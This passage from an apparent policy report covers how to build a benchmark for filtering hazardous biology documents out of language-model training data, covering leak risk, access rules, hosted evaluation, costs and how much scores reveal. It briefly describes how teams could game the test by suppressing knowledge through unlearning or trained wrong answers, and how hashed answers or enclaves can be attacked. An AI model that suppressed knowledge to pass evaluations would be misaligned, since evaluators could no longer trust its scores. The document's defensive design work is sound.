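The risk per team may be higher than 1%. Journals often require researchers to publish their code, and some UK Biobank users accidentally uploaded data along with it. BMJ Group's *Protecting health data at UK Biobank* reports at least 80 legal takedown notices over such uploads. More than 4,000 projects had downloaded data, so there were about 2 notices per 100 projects. Several notices may have concerned the same project, but UK Biobank won't have found every upload. People who publish filtering code could easily make the same mistake.

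Restricting access achieves little if too many people are admitted. At these probabilities, if a leak does as much harm as publication, sharing labels with 50 teams has 39% of the expected harm of publishing them. Labels that would exceed the break-even limit tenfold if published would still exceed it about fourfold if shared with those teams. A private leak may reach fewer people than a public release, which would lower the figure, but a vetted participant may also misuse the labels without leaking them, which would raise it.

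If leaks are independent, the chance that all five parts of the data leak is about 1 in 125,000, because at least one team in each group of ten would have to leak its part. But someone with a random fifth of the labels can train a classifier to find many of the others. Splitting by topic makes this harder, but then the teams are working on different problems and their filters are difficult to compare.

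The teams' risks aren't independent either. They may use the same cloud provider, copy the same faulty script or share a collaborator, and every user of UK Biobank's platform could exploit the missing export check. If the 1% risk came entirely from one shared flaw that exposed every team at once, the chance of a leak would be 1% with either 10 teams or 50. So if every team's risk really is 1%, shared flaws bring the chance of a leak below 39%. For split data, however, shared flaws make a full leak much more likely. A 2% chance that the host exposes everything is 2,500 times larger than 1 in 125,000, so the organiser should spend more effort on the host's security than on dividing the labels more finely.

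### Current rules in the United States and Britain

Neither country wrote its recent rules on biological research and data with labeled text in mind. The main American document, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026), bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes biological agents more harmful, and for life sciences research that involves countries or entities of concern. Purely computational research is exempt unless such an entity is involved. A benchmark would probably count as computational, if it counts as life sciences research at all. A federally funded organiser should still check foreign applicants against the government's lists, which were due in mid-November. Agencies have until mid-January 2027 to issue detailed guidance, and a White House-led group will monitor work that combines AI and biology.

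Access to existing American data depends on which agency holds them. FDD (2026), a think tank that favours tighter controls on China, says the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has cut off foreign adversaries' access to specific databases and is updating its policy on controlled data. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, calls federal biological data "fragmented, siloed, and ungoverned" and proposes one tiered framework to replace the agencies' incompatible agreements.

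The UK government's *Safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026), published on 2 July, sets out how government-funded holders of human genomic data should decide on access, including requests from abroad. The Health Research Authority's *Our response to new guidance on safeguarding UK human genomic data* (2026) says the guidance expects secure data environments, controls on international access and protections based on the Five Safes (safe people, projects, settings, data and outputs). The guidance doesn't cover pathogens or documents about them, but a British organiser could reasonably use the Five Safes as a checklist.

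### Objections to restricted access

Any access restriction will exclude some people who should have access. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy favour well-funded, established institutions over new ones and those in poorer countries. One expert they interviewed wanted a person, rather than automated checks, to evaluate applicants, and another participant in their project asked for free or cheap access for all legitimate users. An organiser can also accept a reference from a known researcher in place of an institutional affiliation, and let anyone enter the proxy track. Even then, an independent researcher with no references will be unable to study the real material.

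Foreign researchers also face a legal obstacle. Under US export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it, even inside the United States, while published information is generally exempt. Restricting an item can therefore create a legal problem that publishing it would have avoided. The organiser should have lawyers classify each tier before applications open, since many of the labels may not be controlled. UK Biobank's three listings all led to Chinese hospitals, which supports the case for excluding whole countries. Doing so would be simpler, but a working export check should have stopped all three listings without excluding anyone, and would also have caught many careless mistakes by researchers elsewhere.

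Gatekeepers may also be slow or biased. Bloomfield and colleagues report that NIH committees can take months to decide on requests for human genetic data, that scientists have found some decisions arbitrary, and that appealing is difficult or impossible. They recommend clear rules, guaranteed deadlines and appeals to a neutral body. A benchmark could promise a decision within, say, 30 days, send appeals to someone outside the organisation, and publish its approval rates by country and type of institution. Teams shouldn't vet their competitors. Delay matters most in an emergency, which is the concern behind *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. A filtering competition is rarely so urgent, so there is usually time for a careful review.

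Outsiders also can't reproduce results that depend on restricted data. Carter and Butchello say that checking others' work should count as a legitimate reason for access whenever possible. An organiser could reserve two places for teams that only want to repeat published results, and keep a frozen copy of the data for them in the workspace. Every competing team should publish its code and its results on the proxy, so that anyone can check that the method works there. Readers without access would still have to trust the checkers about the hazardous documents, but they wouldn't have to rely on the organiser alone.

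The most serious objection is that a weak gate makes people feel safer than they are. In March 2026, a month before the sale listings came to light, the campaign group medConfidential (2026) warned that UK Biobank claimed to run a secure workspace "seemingly without output checking" and that nobody had independently assessed it. An organiser should publish exactly what its gate checks and pay outsiders to try to get through. If the gate stops all of 20 realistic fake applications, the true share of such applications that would get through could still be as high as 14%. If the gate checks only an email address, the organiser should treat anything behind it as public when applying the break-even rule.

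## Running the evaluation as a service

A restricted-access track still lets outsiders read hazardous documents. An organiser can avoid this by offering evaluation as a service, in which participants submit code or models and the organiser runs them on data the participants never see. Researchers in other fields have worked this way for two decades, mostly with data that were too large to send or that they had no right to share. *Evaluation-as-a-Service* (Hanbury, Müller and colleagues, 2015) describes the approach as bringing the algorithms to the data.

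### Submitting a filter

In the stricter version, a team submits its filter as a program packaged with all its dependencies, and the organiser runs the evaluation.

| Step | What the team sees | What the organiser sees |
|---|---|---|
| The organiser publishes a practice pool with labels on proxy knowledge | The whole practice pool | The same |
| The team builds a filter and submits it | Its own filter | The program, including any classifier or blocklist |
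| The organiser runs the filter on a hidden pool | Nothing | The kept and removed documents |
| The organiser trains a model on the kept documents with a fixed recipe | Nothing | The model |
| The organiser tests the model on hidden questions and ordinary benchmarks | The scores | Every answer |

The team can learn about the hidden material only through its scores. Because the organiser learns almost everything about the team's work, the rules should specify who may look at a submission and when the organiser will delete it.

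The hidden pool can come from the same public crawl as the practice pool, as long as only the organiser knows which documents are in it. A team that knew this could build filters around particular documents and use the scores to infer how the organiser classifies them. The pool should be larger than the training run needs, so that a filter can remove 10% of it and still leave enough text.

### Submitting a model

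Alternatively, each team filters a public pool, trains a model and submits the weights.

| Step | What the team sees | What the organiser sees |
|---|---|---|
| The organiser publishes a pool and a training recipe | The whole pool | The same |
| The team filters the pool and trains a model | The filter, the removed set and the model | Nothing |
| The team submits the model | Nothing new | The weights, but not how the team made them |
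| The organiser runs the hidden tests | The scores | Every answer |

This is much cheaper for the organiser because the teams pay for the training, but it is also easier to cheat. A team could train on the unfiltered pool and then apply an unlearning method, or teach the model to give wrong answers about the subject. Either might score as well as a good filter, although a little more training could restore the knowledge, as it did with circuit breaking in *Deep Ignorance*.

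The organiser can catch most of this by requiring each team to submit a list of the documents it kept, then retraining the leading entries from those lists. Retraining won't produce identical weights, but the scores should differ by no more than they usually do between repeated runs. The organiser could also train each submitted model briefly on proxy documents before testing it, which would expose knowledge that a team had suppressed rather than removed.

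Submitting a filter is a better default than submitting a model when the subject is hazardous. Teams without computing power can take part, and the organiser knows exactly how each filter's score was produced. Submitting a model makes sense if the organiser can't afford the training.

### Contests that already work this way

The closest precedent for filtering a pool comes from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search technology. Its 2015 Total Recall track asked systems to find, as nearly as possible, every relevant document in a collection while submitting few irrelevant ones. For the sensitive collections, each team had to submit a virtual machine (a complete simulated computer) that did the whole task without human help. A server sent the program a label for each document it picked, marking it relevant or not. The team didn't see these labels and received only a curve showing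 the number of relevant documents found against the number submitted. An organiser could return the same kind of curve for a hazard filter.

TIRA, a platform that has hosted software submissions since 2012, shows how to protect a test set from the programs that read it. Hanbury and colleagues describe the original procedure, in which TIRA copied a team's virtual machine into a closed environment, turned off its internet access and ran the software on the test data. TIRA then kept the output and deleted the copy, along with anything the software had saved there. By 2015 one series of contests had collected more than 150 programs this way. When the organisers of a well-known language-processing contest moved it to TIRA that year, 16 teams took part, no fewer than before.

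The platform's developers later rebuilt it around containers, which are lighter than virtual machines. According to *The Information Retrieval Experiment Platform* (2023), 71 of the 170 teams registered for two contests that year submitted software, producing 647 runs. TIRA's cluster had 24 gaming graphics cards, enough to run small classifiers but far too few to train language models of the size a filtering benchmark needs. *DEEP* (2026) describes a newer container platform, built for machine translation and text recognition, that also measures the computing resources each entry uses. A filtering benchmark would need that feature, because a filter is of little use if running it takes more computing power than training the model.

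The nearest precedent for testing a submitted model is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit consortium MLCommons. It has one set of prompts for practice and another that stays hidden (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025). The prompts cover 12 categories of hazard, including indiscriminate weapons. A group of specially trained models judges the responses, people check a small percentage of the judgements, and each system gets one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. AILuminate grades how a finished chatbot responds to a single message, so a filtering benchmark couldn't reuse its scoring, but it could also have a standing organisation keep the hidden prompts and maintain the service.

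That arrangement addresses a common weakness. Hanbury and colleagues warn that funding often ends with the research project, and the data and servers disappear unless somebody else pays for them. They also found that participants left rented machines running idle at the organiser's expense. Hopfgartner, Hanbury and Muller (2018) later published a journal version of the paper as *Evaluation-as-a-service for the computational sciences*. The main new expense for a filtering benchmark is training a large model for each entry, which none of the contests behind the paper had to do.

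### What each entry costs

Training a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might achieve 40% of that, so

hours = 6 × parameters × tokens / (0.4 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600)

The table applies this formula at $4 an hour and compares it with published figures for the same size of run.

| Parameters and training tokens | H100-hours by the formula | Cost | Published H100-hours |
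|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million, 8.2 billion | 14 | $56 | 26 (DCLM) |
| 1 billion, 20 billion | 83 | $330 | None |
| 1.4 billion, 28.8 billion | 168 | $670 | 240 (DCLM) |
| 6.9 billion, 138 billion | 4,000 | $16,000 | 3,700 (DCLM) |
| 6.9 billion, 550 billion | 15,800 | $63,000 | 15,600 (*Deep Ignorance*) |

The formula underestimates the cost of small models, which use the chips less efficiently. The 1-billion-parameter model would cost about $480 at the efficiency Li and colleagues expect for DCLM's 1.4-billion-parameter model. The close match for *Deep Ignorance* is partly luck. Its training program repeated some calculations to save memory, which raised the number of operations by more than a third, but it also reached 56% of the chips' maximum speed.

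Running the filter can cost more than training the model. Filtering about 400 million documents for *Deep Ignorance* took 80 H100s a day and a half and cost about $11,500. At the same rate, scanning enough of that pool for a 20-billion-token training run would cost around $460, compared with $330 for the training itself. Better engineering should reduce this a lot. Based on the paper's count of arithmetic operations, the whole scan could have taken about 53 chip-hours at 40% utilisation, instead of the 2,880 it used. The organiser should therefore limit each filter's running time and give teams a way to test it on their own machines.

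The 647 runs that TIRA handled would have cost about $510,000 at $790 each for scanning and training. A competition can avoid this expense by having most submissions sort only 500 hazardous documents and 100,000 harmless ones, which costs about $3 per filter and gives a good estimate of its error rate. The organiser might then train small models for the best 20 filters ($16,000) and large ones for four finalists and an unfiltered baseline. The large models would cost $315,000, plus $46,000 for scanning. The total of about $377,000 is less than the $476,000 computing contract that covered all the pretraining for *Deep Ignorance*.

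### What small models can show

This plan depends on small models ranking filters correctly. The evidence that they can is decent but comes mostly from quality filtering. *DataDecide* (2025) trained models on 25 collections of text and tested whether small models could predict which of two collections would produce the better 1-billion-parameter model. Rankings from 150-million-parameter models were right in about 80% of comparisons. If the same rate held for 20 competing filters, about 38 of the 190 pairs would be in the wrong order. Competing filters may also be more alike than those 25 collections, which would make them harder to rank. Small models are therefore a reasonable way to choose four or five finalists, but it would be unwise to use them to pick the winner.

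The choice of test matters at least as much as the size of the model. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that on some benchmarks, models score above chance only after a lot of training. Benchmarks of hazardous knowledge are probably among them. *Deep Ignorance* trained its unfiltered 6.9-billion-parameter model until it reached 50% on WMDP-Bio, which took 550 billion tokens. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens would probably guess on most of the questions, whether or not its training data was filtered.

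Evaluators can still measure how well small models predict hazardous text, as Rathi and Radford did with medical text. Their paper, *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used models of only 521 million parameters to trace the whole trade-off between losing medicine and losing biology, as the share of all tokens removed rose from 3% to 50%. Token filtering beat document filtering at every model size, but the gap widened as the models grew, so small models gave the right order for the two methods but underestimated the difference. *DataDecide* also found that small models predict larger models' results better when the test measures the probability they assign to an answer instead of counting correct choices.

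The organiser therefore needs a few hundred hidden passages, rather than hidden questions, to test the small models, and can use the questions for the large ones. Only a handful of finalists are then tested on the questions, which also limits how much anyone can learn about the questions from the scores.

### How much a score gives away

A team learns something about the hidden test from every score it receives. A score that can take L values gives at most log₂ L bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. So k scores give at most k × log₂ L bits.

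Suppose the hidden test has 500 questions with four options each. The answer key contains up to 1,000 bits, because picking one option out of four takes two bits. The table shows the most a team could learn from different kinds of score.

| What the organiser returns | Possible values | Bits per score | Bits after 5 submissions | Bits after 200 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact number correct | 501 | 9.0 | 45 | 1,790, more than the whole key |
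| Percentage rounded to the nearest 5 points | 21 | 4.4 | 22 | 880 |
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 | 5 | 200 |

Limiting the number of submissions helps far more than rounding the scores. In the theoretical worst case, five exact scores would reveal less than 5% of the key, while 200 rounded scores could reveal most of it. An honest team would learn much less. The submission limit has to cover the whole competition, because 20 teams with five submissions each could pool 100 scores.

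Random noise limits the information in a score about as well as rounding does. If the organiser adds noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 points to a score between 0 and 100, the result carries at most about 4.3 bits. The organiser must add the same noise each time an entry is resubmitted, or a team could average it away. Noise also makes close entries harder to rank, so an organiser who already rounds has little reason to add it.

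The limit applies to everything the team receives, including scores for each topic, running times, memory use and error messages. An organiser who uses a platform like *DEEP* should keep the platform's detailed measurements private and tell the team only whether the program finished within its limits.

Some bits are also more valuable than others. A single bit might reveal whether the organiser treats a whole subject as hazardous, which could matter more than the answers to 20 individual questions. No formula accounts for this, so reviewers should identify the most sensitive yes-or-no question about the hidden material and assume that a determined team could get the answer.

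Exact scores are still useful for research once the competition is over. The organiser can calculate them on questions it has never used for feedback and give each finalist one exact score, which contains at most nine bits of information.

### The Ladder mechanism

A stage that takes little compute and receives hundreds of submissions needs something better than a cap on submissions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a leaderboard designed for this situation, though its purpose is accuracy rather than secrecy. A team that keeps adjusting its entry in response to leaderboard scores eventually fits the quirks of the test set, and its public score stops reflecting how good the entry is.

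In this mechanism, the organiser chooses a step size, η, and records each team's best error rate so far. If a new submission lowers that rate by more than η, the team sees the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it sees its old best again, and learns only that the new submission didn't improve on it by more than η.

An error rate can fall by a step of η only about 1/η times before it reaches zero, so nearly all the feedback consists of repeats. Blum and Hardt show that everything a team sees in k rounds fits into

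(1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits

With a step of 5 percentage points (η = 0.05), the Ladder reveals at most 307 bits over 200 submissions, compared with 880 for scores rounded to 5 points. After 1,000 submissions, the Ladder's limit is 358 bits, compared with about 4,400 for rounded scores. For five submissions, the formula gives 190 bits, far above the 22 in the table, so the Ladder adds nothing when a cap is already tight. It belongs in the $3 stage of the competition and not in the expensive stages.

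Rounding alone doesn't protect accuracy either. Blum and Hardt simulated a team that submitted random guesses and used the scores to combine those guesses into a final entry. On a conventional leaderboard with 4,000 hidden labels, that entry scored well above chance, but it did no better than chance on fresh data. The bias grows with the square root of the number of submissions, even if the organiser rounds scores to about 1.6 points. The Ladder's worst-case error grows only with the logarithm of that number.

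One version of the Ladder needs no chosen step size and releases a score only when the improvement is larger than its own standard error. Blum and Hardt applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a commercial competition site. The rankings hardly changed, and the few differences among the top ten were not statistically significant. Because that contest had little overfitting to begin with, the test shows that the Ladder does no harm to an ordinary competition. The evidence that it helps in a hostile competition comes from the simulation.

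A team can weaken the protection by entering under several names. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of test examples needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so if a team has ten accounts, the test set must be ten times larger. Vetting participants takes less work than writing ten times as many questions.

A filtering benchmark also has two scores to protect, one for the knowledge removed and one for general ability. The simplest approach is to set a pass mark for general ability, measured on public tests, and use the Ladder only for the hazardous subject. Teams will find this frustrating, because many small but real improvements will get no response.

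### Enclaves, hashed answers and encrypted matching

So far the teams have had to trust the organiser to run the right tests and keep the submissions private. A secure enclave can reduce the need for that trust. The enclave is a protected part of a computer whose memory the processor encrypts, so that even the computer's owner can't easily read it. The processor also signs a statement identifying the program inside, and outsiders can check that statement. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running AI safety benchmarks in enclaves, so that users can verify a result without seeing the model or the test data.

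In a filtering benchmark, an enclave could let a company enter a filter or model that it doesn't want the organiser to copy. *Attestable Audits* acknowledges that everyone still has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and it cites BadRAM, a practical attack on enclaves. An enclave also proves only which program ran, not whether the questions were good, and it doesn't limit what the scores reveal.

Hashed answers would remove the need for a host. *Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes publishing the questions openly with each answer replaced by its hash. Experts write the questions and hash their own answers. Other experts answer the same questions and hash their answers too. The person compiling the test keeps only the questions on which the hashes agree, and never sees an answer. Anyone can then test a model by hashing its answers and checking for matches.

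An attacker can still guess answers and check them against the hashes. Bricman suggests a deliberately slow hash that takes one processor core about a minute, so trying 10,000 technical terms on one question would take a week on one core, or less than two hours on 100. A language model can shorten the search by putting the most likely answers first, and the hash then confirms which one is right, so the attacker doesn't have to verify it. Each hash also mixes in the question, a step called salting, so an attacker has to start again on every question. Bricman concedes that slow hashing and salting are the protocol's only defences against guessing with a model's help, and that the aim is to make guessing require a lot of computation rather than to make it impossible.

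The format has other problems as a filtering benchmark. Multiple-choice questions could be solved in at most four guesses, so every answer has to be obscure and have exactly one accepted spelling. Small models can rarely produce such answers, with or without filtering. The questions are public and may reveal more than the answers. The protocol also doesn't check that developers report their scores honestly.

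SecureDNA uses encrypted matching to screen DNA orders against a secret list of hazards. When teams train their own models on a public pool, the organiser could use a similar system to count how many secretly labeled documents remain in a team's training data, without seeing the data or revealing the labels. Exact matching is enough because every team starts from identical copies, although it would miss a document that a team had edited. The count is a score, so the same limits on submissions apply.

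Baum and colleagues designed SecureDNA to detect unusual patterns of matches that suggest someone is trying to reconstruct the list. But Sherman and colleagues found that, in the version they analysed, the servers holding the secret material did not identify who was contacting them, so someone could have got around the rate limits. The system also could not always detect altered responses from the hazard database. To avoid similar problems, a benchmark's scoring service should verify each team's identity with every submission and sign every score it returns.

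### The risks of a single host

A hosted benchmark puts the hidden tests, the labels, every team's filter and every removed set in one place. That may still be safer than sharing them. Under the invented probabilities used for the restricted-access track, 50 teams with downloads had a 39% chance of at least one leak, while the host had a 2% chance of failing. But a leak from the host could expose far more, especially because several removed sets for the same pool reveal more together than separately. The organiser should delete each removed set as soon as training finishes and keep the hidden questions on a machine that never runs the teams' code. Hanbury and colleagues warn that organisers may be held responsible for any security failure, so a university group should talk to its lawyers before accepting the role.

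The teams' code is the most obvious threat, because a filter has to read the hidden documents to do its job. TIRA's precautions are a good starting point. The organiser's software can also discard everything a filter outputs except its decision to keep or remove each document. The remaining threat is the trained model, because a malicious or badly broken filter might keep the hazardous documents and remove the harmless ones, and the organiser would then train a model on the hazardous documents. The organiser should keep each model on the host until it has checked how much the filter removed and tested the model.

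Teams also need protection against the organiser, who could make mistakes, favour a friend's entry or quietly change the test. The organiser shouldn't be allowed to compete. Before the competition opens, the organiser can publish a hash of the complete test file with a long random number added, so that guessing the contents from the hash is impractical. An outside auditor who later receives the file and the number can confirm that the test hasn't changed. A second institution could also rerun a few entries. Neither the hash nor the reruns would reveal the test to the public.

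The drawback researchers will notice most is that they can't examine their filter's mistakes. In VISCERAL, a series of medical-imaging contests run in the cloud, participants complained of losing control because they couldn't look at the data. Hanbury and colleagues add that a program may fail on test data in ways it never did on training data, and its developers may find out only after the contest has ended. A filter's most important failures are the hazardous documents it missed, and the organiser can't show those to anyone. The organiser can report how many harmless news articles, scientific papers and forum posts the filter wrongly removed, but only once and in rounded numbers. The researchers can then look for similar pages in the practice pool, all of which they can read.
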